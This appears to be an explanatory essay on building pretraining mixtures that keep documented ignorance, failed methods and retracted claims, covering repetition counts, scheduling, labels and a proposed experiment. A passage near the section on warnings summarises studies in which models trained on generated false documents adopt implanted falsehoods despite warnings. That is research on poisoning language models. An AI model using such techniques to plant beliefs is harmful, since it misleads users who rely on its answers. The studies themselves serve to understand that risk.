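A thought experiment shows what a model could and couldn't learn from admissions of ignorance in text. One corpus consists of a billion true statements, each giving someone's birthday. For 200 million of these people, the birthday is stated only once. A second corpus contains the same statements plus all 250 million admissions that their writers could honestly have made, such as "I don't know when she was born".

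Kalai and colleagues' theorem covers both versions because it allows "I don't know" in the training text and counts it as a valid response. The figures below assume that the model's probabilities match its training text and that people's questions come in the same proportions as the statements in the corpus.

| | True statements only | Admissions added |
|---|---|---|
| Birthdays stated | 1,000 million | 1,000 million |
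| Admissions | 0 | 250 million |
| Birthdays stated only once | 200 million | 200 million |
| Responses that give a date | 100% | 80% |
| Responses that are wrong, at least | 19% | 15% |
| Dates that are wrong, at least | 19% | 19% |

The second model outputs "I don't know" a fifth of the time because people admit ignorance at that rate in its training text. It makes fewer errors overall, but the minimum error rate among the dates it does give is unchanged, because it has not learned which dates it is likely to get wrong.

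An author's "I don't know" reflects what the author knows, not what the model has learned. Someone on a forum may write that they don't know Einstein's birthday, although the date appears in the corpus thousands of times. A local newspaper may give a retired teacher's birthday only once, in an obituary. The obituary writer knew the date and so had no ignorance to admit, but the model may well fail to retain it. A model that copied these authors would abstain on Einstein's birthday and guess the teacher's, when it should do the opposite.

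Developers can do better in post-training because they can test the model itself. They can ask it the same question many times, check whether its answers are consistent and correct, and reward it for abstaining on the questions it gets wrong. This requires records of what that particular model knows, which no human author could have written.

Admissions of ignorance could still help in other ways. A model could learn from them how to state ignorance well, and post-training could then strengthen that behavior, as with backtracking in Countdown. The model might also learn that people admit ignorance more often about obscure subjects and become more cautious about them. Both effects are plausible, but the results for GPT-5 nano suggest that existing text already contains enough admissions for a model to learn how to express ignorance.

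Keeping statements of ignorance in training data helps most clearly with questions that nobody can answer. When the packaging-film group writes that it can't tell whether the bacterium digests the plastic or only the softener, probably nobody else can either, since no one else has studied that bacterium on that film. A model trained on that sentence could correctly report that the question was open as of the report's date. Without it, the model might infer from the 40 percent figure that the bacterium digests plastic. The sentence wouldn't help the model judge whether it has learned a fact that other people know, such as which company supplied the film.

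## Choosing a data mixture that keeps this material

Documented ignorance can teach a model which methods failed and which questions were open on a given date, though it may not teach the model the limits of its own knowledge. A corpus builder who wants a model to learn more about failed methods and open questions has six main options and can combine them.

| Option | What it adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
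| Loosen the quality filter | Forum threads and short notices that a crawler has already collected | A lot of unrelated poor text comes back too |
| Repeat scarce sources | More weight for text the builder already has | Each pass adds less, and the model may memorise the text |
| Attach notices and outcomes | Failed claims together with the reasons they failed | The model may learn the claim and not the warning |
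| Label text by status | A signal in every document | Somebody has to find out the status |
| Collect new records | Failures that nobody has published | Researchers' time and consent |
| Generate dead ends | Unlimited examples of backtracking | No new facts about what fails in a laboratory |

### Loosening the filter

Switching off a quality filter recovers dead ends, but it also brings back a lot of unrelated text. In the invented count from the section on filtering, the filter kept a tenth of the words and 20 of the 500 dead ends. Recovering the other 480 means accepting nine million more words, or nearly 19,000 per dead end. A classifier built to find dead ends would bring back far less unrelated text, though someone would first have to label examples for it.

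A looser filter can still be better than repeating a very small set of pages. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) mixed the pages that DCLM's classifier rated highest with general web text. After 30 billion tokens of training, the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 2.33 with roughly the top 10 percent of pages and 2.80 with the top 1 percent. The top 1 percent came to only 26 million tokens, so a model would have gone through it about 115 times even if it made up just a tenth of the training text.

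*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that small models trained on German text did better after 3.6 passes through 28 billion strictly filtered tokens than after one pass through 100 billion more varied ones. This is compatible with the apparently contrary result above, because 3.6 passes is modest repetition compared with 115. Neither experiment tracked records of failure. Sedova and colleagues measured loss on the classifier's own training examples, which favours text that resembles popular answers.

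### What 15 passes are worth

Suppose a builder has found 10 billion tokens of suitable text for a corpus of 15 trillion, or about 0.07 percent. Raising that share to 1 percent takes 150 billion tokens, or 15 passes through the same text, and the extra 140 billion tokens have to replace other text. The 200 million tokens of referee reports imagined earlier would need 750 passes to reach 1 percent.

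Early language models mostly trained on their text once, according to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026). In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating text for up to about four passes was nearly as good as using new text. According to Sedova and colleagues' summary of that work, meaningful gains continued until roughly 16 passes and ended at 40. Four passes became a rule of thumb, and *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes recent models that trained on 570 billion high-quality tokens exactly four times.

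Sedova and colleagues estimate the value of r passes through U different tokens, measured in new tokens, as

U × [1 + k(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/k))].

The number k sets how slowly repeated text loses its value, and researchers have to estimate it for each kind of text. The table uses two invented values of k for the 10 billion tokens.

| Passes | Share of corpus | Worth in new tokens, k = 5 | Worth in new tokens, k = 15 |
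|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 4 | 0.27% | 33 billion | 37 billion |
| 15 | 1.0% | 57 billion | 101 billion |
| 40 | 2.7% | 60 billion | 149 billion |

The formula is optimistic because it never predicts harm from an extra pass. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared many of their runs on repeated text with a single pass through the same text, and about a quarter of those runs ended up worse.

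The four-pass rule is too strict here because it comes from experiments that repeated the entire corpus. A model memorises a repeated source more slowly when it is mixed with new text. Across more than 2,000 training runs, Sedova and colleagues found that the best number of passes through a scarce source reached 15 to 20. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found much lower numbers, about five for mathematics and fewer for Wikipedia, code and medical text. But documented ignorance is far rarer than their scarce sources, which supplied 2.5 to 10 percent of the training text in a single pass and so 12.5 to 50 percent in five.

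With a 100-billion-parameter model, the example here has nearly the same proportions as one of the German-language tests by Sedova and colleagues.

| | German test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce text | 50 million tokens | 10 billion tokens |
| All training text | About 54 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
| Share after one pass | 0.09% | 0.07% |
| Parameters per scarce token | 11 | 10 |
| Best share | 1.9%, or about 20 passes | Unknown |

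The example model is nearly 200 times as large, so this is an extrapolation, but results from Chai and Xiong give it some support. When they trained models of different sizes on the same text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. The best number barely changed when the amount of text grew with the model. Fifteen passes is therefore a reasonable starting point for 10 billion tokens, but not for a source a hundredth of that size.

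The type of text and the spacing of repeats could both change how many passes a source tolerates. Chai and Xiong found that sources with a less varied vocabulary, such as code, tolerate fewer passes, while Li and colleagues found that text a model predicts easily tolerates more. Terse, repetitive notebook entries could therefore tolerate either fewer passes or more. Repeating each portion of text many times in a row raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats across the run, while shuffling the order within each pass changed it by less than 0.01.

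A model may also learn almost nothing from a source whose share of the training text is below some threshold. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text. When biographies made up 20 percent of the text, a model with 70 million parameters could recall almost none of them, even after training on each about 3,000 times. At shares above 30 percent, its recall improved steadily. Their explanation is that, at the lower share, a small model lowers its loss more by using its limited capacity on the web text.

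Larger models have lower thresholds, so the 20 percent figure doesn't apply to a model of current size. But 0.07 percent could still be too little for a model to retain the fact that weighing fails under slime. Training on a random subset of the biographies helped, because each one then appeared more often while their total share stayed the same. A builder could likewise keep fewer, better records of failure and repeat them. Gandhi and colleagues' results with Countdown suggest that a model needs much less text to learn the habit of backtracking.

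### Early or late in training

Saving a scarce source for the last stage of training raises its share of that stage's data without extra passes. If the last stage uses 300 billion tokens, one pass through the source's 10 billion makes up 3.3 percent of it. Loss also falls especially fast near the end of training, when developers lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model.

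But that reduction also means that a model trains on its best text when each token changes it least, as Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* They propose starting the late stage with smaller batches, so that the same text produces more adjustments. On a 15-billion-parameter model, this raised the average benchmark score by 1.70 points over a common schedule. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) calls saving the best data for the end "a flawed heuristic".

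In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) tested a source about as rare as the one in the example, with 4 million tokens in a run of 4 billion. Mixing general text into the last stage of training helped the model learn more from the scarce text in all three fields they tried. Moving some of the scarce text earlier helped further with mathematics and instructions, but not with code.

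*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, makes a stronger case for including specialised text early. Its researchers mixed 300 million tokens of music notation, chemistry or proofs into 200 billion tokens of pretraining, then trained further on the same specialised text. Models that saw some of this text from the start reached the same loss with up to 1.75 times less pretraining. The company sells help with such choices, but it also reports that very small sources do better when added later.

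A sensible first attempt would be to spread 13 of the 15 passes over the first 14.7 trillion tokens, at about 0.9 percent of the mixture, and put the other two in the last 300 billion, at 6.7 percent. A much higher share at the end would be risky, because in the code experiments of *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), high shares of specialised text helped when they began early but did harm when they began late.

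### Warnings and labels

Repeating a retracted paper 15 times also repeats its false claim 15 times, so the effect depends on whether models learn from the attached notice. The evidence so far is discouraging. *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report, describes models trained on documents in which the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold, with warnings that the story was false. The models still predicted that Sheeran would beat a 12-second runner "by a massive margin". Repeating the warnings did not solve the problem. Naming the real winner worked better, but the models still treated the six false claims tested as true 39.9 percent of the time on average.

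Retracted findings could be harder to correct than a story about a singer, because they usually sound plausible. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 generated documents for each false claim, with no warnings that the claims were false. Plausible falsehoods, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, affected the model's recipes and cost estimates, and the model mostly held to them in a debate with another model. Claims that contradicted basic science were much less stable. Few retracted papers have close to 40,000 documents repeating their claims, so the effect should be weaker in an ordinary corpus.

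These experiments added documents to finished models, and warnings might work differently in pretraining. A commenter on the forum page for *Negation Neglect*, the research behind the news report, suggests that models may have learned to discount denials because people online call so many things "fake news". The wording of a notice also seems to matter. In informal tests, the forum user gabeorosan found that models mostly ignored "The document below is false", but that a rebuttal of about the same length by a credible expert significantly reduced the effect.

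A builder could therefore do more than put "withdrawn" at the top of the paper with the integral. They could rewrite it as a short account that first states that the integral converges, then explains why the author thought otherwise and which steps depended on the mistake. The false claim would appear once, as an error, rather than throughout 20 pages of confident argument. This approach is untested and would take more work than attaching a notice.

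Labelling every document is technically easy. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) attached a line to each training document giving its type, language, field and source, and such a line could also include "retracted" or "open as of 2024". Finding a document's correct status is harder, especially for open questions, which somebody may have answered since.

Coarse labels may do little. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with a web address or precise quality score before each document matched the benchmark results of one trained on 100 billion tokens without them, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. Those benchmarks didn't test whether models distrust unreliable text. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) comes closer, finding that when a search tool supplied documents with their sources, models ignored the sources in judging reliability, even when the prompt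 asked them to consider the sources.

### Collecting failures at the source

Lee argues that unpublished failures are the largest untapped collection of human-written text, at a time when developers are running short of it. But the collection still has to be written. If 100,000 researchers each wrote 20 records a year of 500 tokens, they would produce a billion tokens, or 0.007 percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus. At ten minutes per record, each researcher would spend a little over three hours a year. The collection could be very useful in a search tool long before it was large enough to matter in pretraining.

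To avoid too many trivial reports, Lee sets different thresholds for different types of failure. A sound null result is almost always worth reporting. A flawed method is worth reporting only if the mistake is common enough that a warning would keep others from repeating it. An ambiguous failure should be labeled as ambiguous. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that an inconclusive record should specify what further measurement would settle the question.

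A model can learn the wrong lesson from a negative study that doesn't discuss statistical power. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, an article in an investor's newsletter, cites a review of 234 negative studies in leading medical journals, which found that only 30 percent of the studies discussed it.

The article also describes a group at Cambridge, led by the genome-editing researcher Alasdair Russell, that logs its discussions as they happen. Ideas become points in a diagram that branch, merge, or end when people stop pursuing them. Air Street Press recommends six fields for each decision, which might look like this for the packaging film:

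| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence at the time | Other groups have weighed thicker films |
| Options | Weigh the film, or measure carbon dioxide |
| Expected result, confidence and cost | Weighing: visible loss, 70 percent sure, one week. Carbon dioxide: clear signal, 90 percent sure, one month |
| Choice and reason | Weighing, because it is quick |
| What happened | The film got heavier because of the slime |
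| Change of view | Weighing won't work for thin film under thick slime |

The student has to fill in the first four fields before knowing the result, or hindsight will make the failure look obvious. Even honest records usually include an outcome only for the chosen option. If a laboratory never uses an expensive microscope because it doesn't own one, a model trained on its records could learn that the microscope is seldom useful. Air Street Press suggests that funders should sometimes pay a laboratory to try its second choice as well.

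Automated laboratories avoid much of the paperwork. A robotic chemist in Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days, using each result to choose the next experiments, so it recorded failures as well as successes. People had chosen its goal and the ingredients it could vary, and the method required quick, standardised results. For slower experiments, Chauhan proposes public databases of null results that list each result's hypothesis, protocol, effect size, confidence interval and origin. NegBioDB already holds millions of simpler records of this kind.

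### Lee's two experiments

In April 2026, Lee published designs for two experiments, but no results. In one, the clinical-trial test mentioned earlier, models would estimate the chance of success for each of 200 to 500 trials from what was known when it started. Lee expects the models to be too optimistic about the trials that failed.

The design needs two changes. It should use only trials that reported results after the models were trained, because the models may have learned earlier outcomes in training. It should also compare the average prediction with the actual success rate, because Lee's main score measures only whether a model ranks successes above failures. A model that gave every success a 90 percent chance and every failure 80 percent would get a perfect score while being far too optimistic.

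The other experiment would compare forecasts from models given no background material, related successes, related failures, both, or both with the causes of failure classified. Lee predicts that successes alone will make forecasts worse and that classified failures will help most. Both experiments prompt existing models, so even clear results wouldn't show whether to include failures in pretraining data. The second would, however, show whether to include them in a search tool, which is cheaper to build and easier to correct.

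### Generated text

Generated text is the cheapest way to teach backtracking, and it can also provide more training text from a scarce source. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), a small model trained on 14 billion tokens of filtered web text plus 14 billion of rewritten text averaged 36.9 percent on 22 tasks, compared with 35.6 percent for one trained on 28 billion tokens of filtered text alone. Gu and colleagues also found that adding compact rewordings helped models remember facts from a rare source.

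Rewording the student's notebook entry in five ways could therefore work better than repeating it five times. The builder would have to check that each version keeps the failure and its scope.

### Too much abstention, and private text

A model trained on many admissions of ignorance might abstain when it knows the answer. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and loses a point for each error, for a score of 60. If it then abstains on 20 questions at random, it will avoid about four errors but lose about 16 correct answers, and its score will fall to about 48. Dates on the training documents would help with questions that someone has since answered, and post-training can correct some of the other unnecessary abstentions.

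Notebooks and referee reports also contain things their authors never meant to publish. Bisht and colleagues want training data to include what publishing discards, but they say developers must first deal with reviewers' consent, privacy and copyright. Repeating a confidential report 15 times in training also makes a model more likely to reproduce it. Developers could start with text whose authors chose to make it public and agreed to its reuse. They could also ask funders to seek permission for future notebooks at the start of a project.

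### A controlled comparison

Researchers could test the 15-pass mixture on a much smaller scale, but only if they shrink the scarce source too. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) predicted the best share of general web text for a 1.17-billion-parameter model from runs with a sixteenth as many tokens. With the full scarce source, these short runs repeated it too little, and the prediction was off by 85 percentage points. The error fell to 10 points when they also cut the source to a sixteenth of its size.

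A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens, would use 1/75 as much text as the example. The 10 billion scarce tokens would shrink to 133 million, and 15 passes over them would still make up 1 percent of the training tokens. Researchers could train five versions that differ only in that 1 percent.

| Version | What fills the 2 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Successful methods and settled claims from the same sources, fields and years, 15 passes |
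| Full records | Documented ignorance with dates, reasons and corrections, 15 passes |
| Single pass | The full records once, and new general text |
| Bare records | The full records without dates, reasons or corrections, 15 passes |
| Generated | Dead ends written by another model, 15 passes |

Comparing the full records with ordinary text would show whether the failures themselves help, or whether any additional text about research would do the same. As in the notebook experiment proposed earlier, the bare version would test the value of explanations, and the generated version would test the value of human records. Running each version three times would take about 0.2 percent of the computing needed to train the 100-billion-parameter model once.

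After giving each model the same post-training, the researchers would ask it to predict the results of recent studies, choose between methods and identify open questions. Some of the studies should come from laboratories whose records were not in the training text, because such records might help only the group that wrote them, a concern Air Street Press raises about decision histories. General benchmarks would show whether the models had lost other abilities, and questions with known answers would show whether they declined to answer too often.

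The researchers should test for false claims with tasks that depend on a retracted finding, as well as with direct questions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents and found that the models' choices in a card game could shift towards the false answer even on facts they still answered correctly. The researchers could score written answers with a measure that Chauhan proposes, which is 1 minus the share of supporting citations that go to retracted papers without a warning. An answer with ten supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers without a warning, would score 0.8.

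A model with 1 billion parameters may be too weak to forecast research at all, and Gu and colleagues found that small models can learn nothing from a rare source that larger models memorize well. The researchers should therefore repeat the comparison at two or three model sizes and decide beforehand how large an improvement would be worthwhile.
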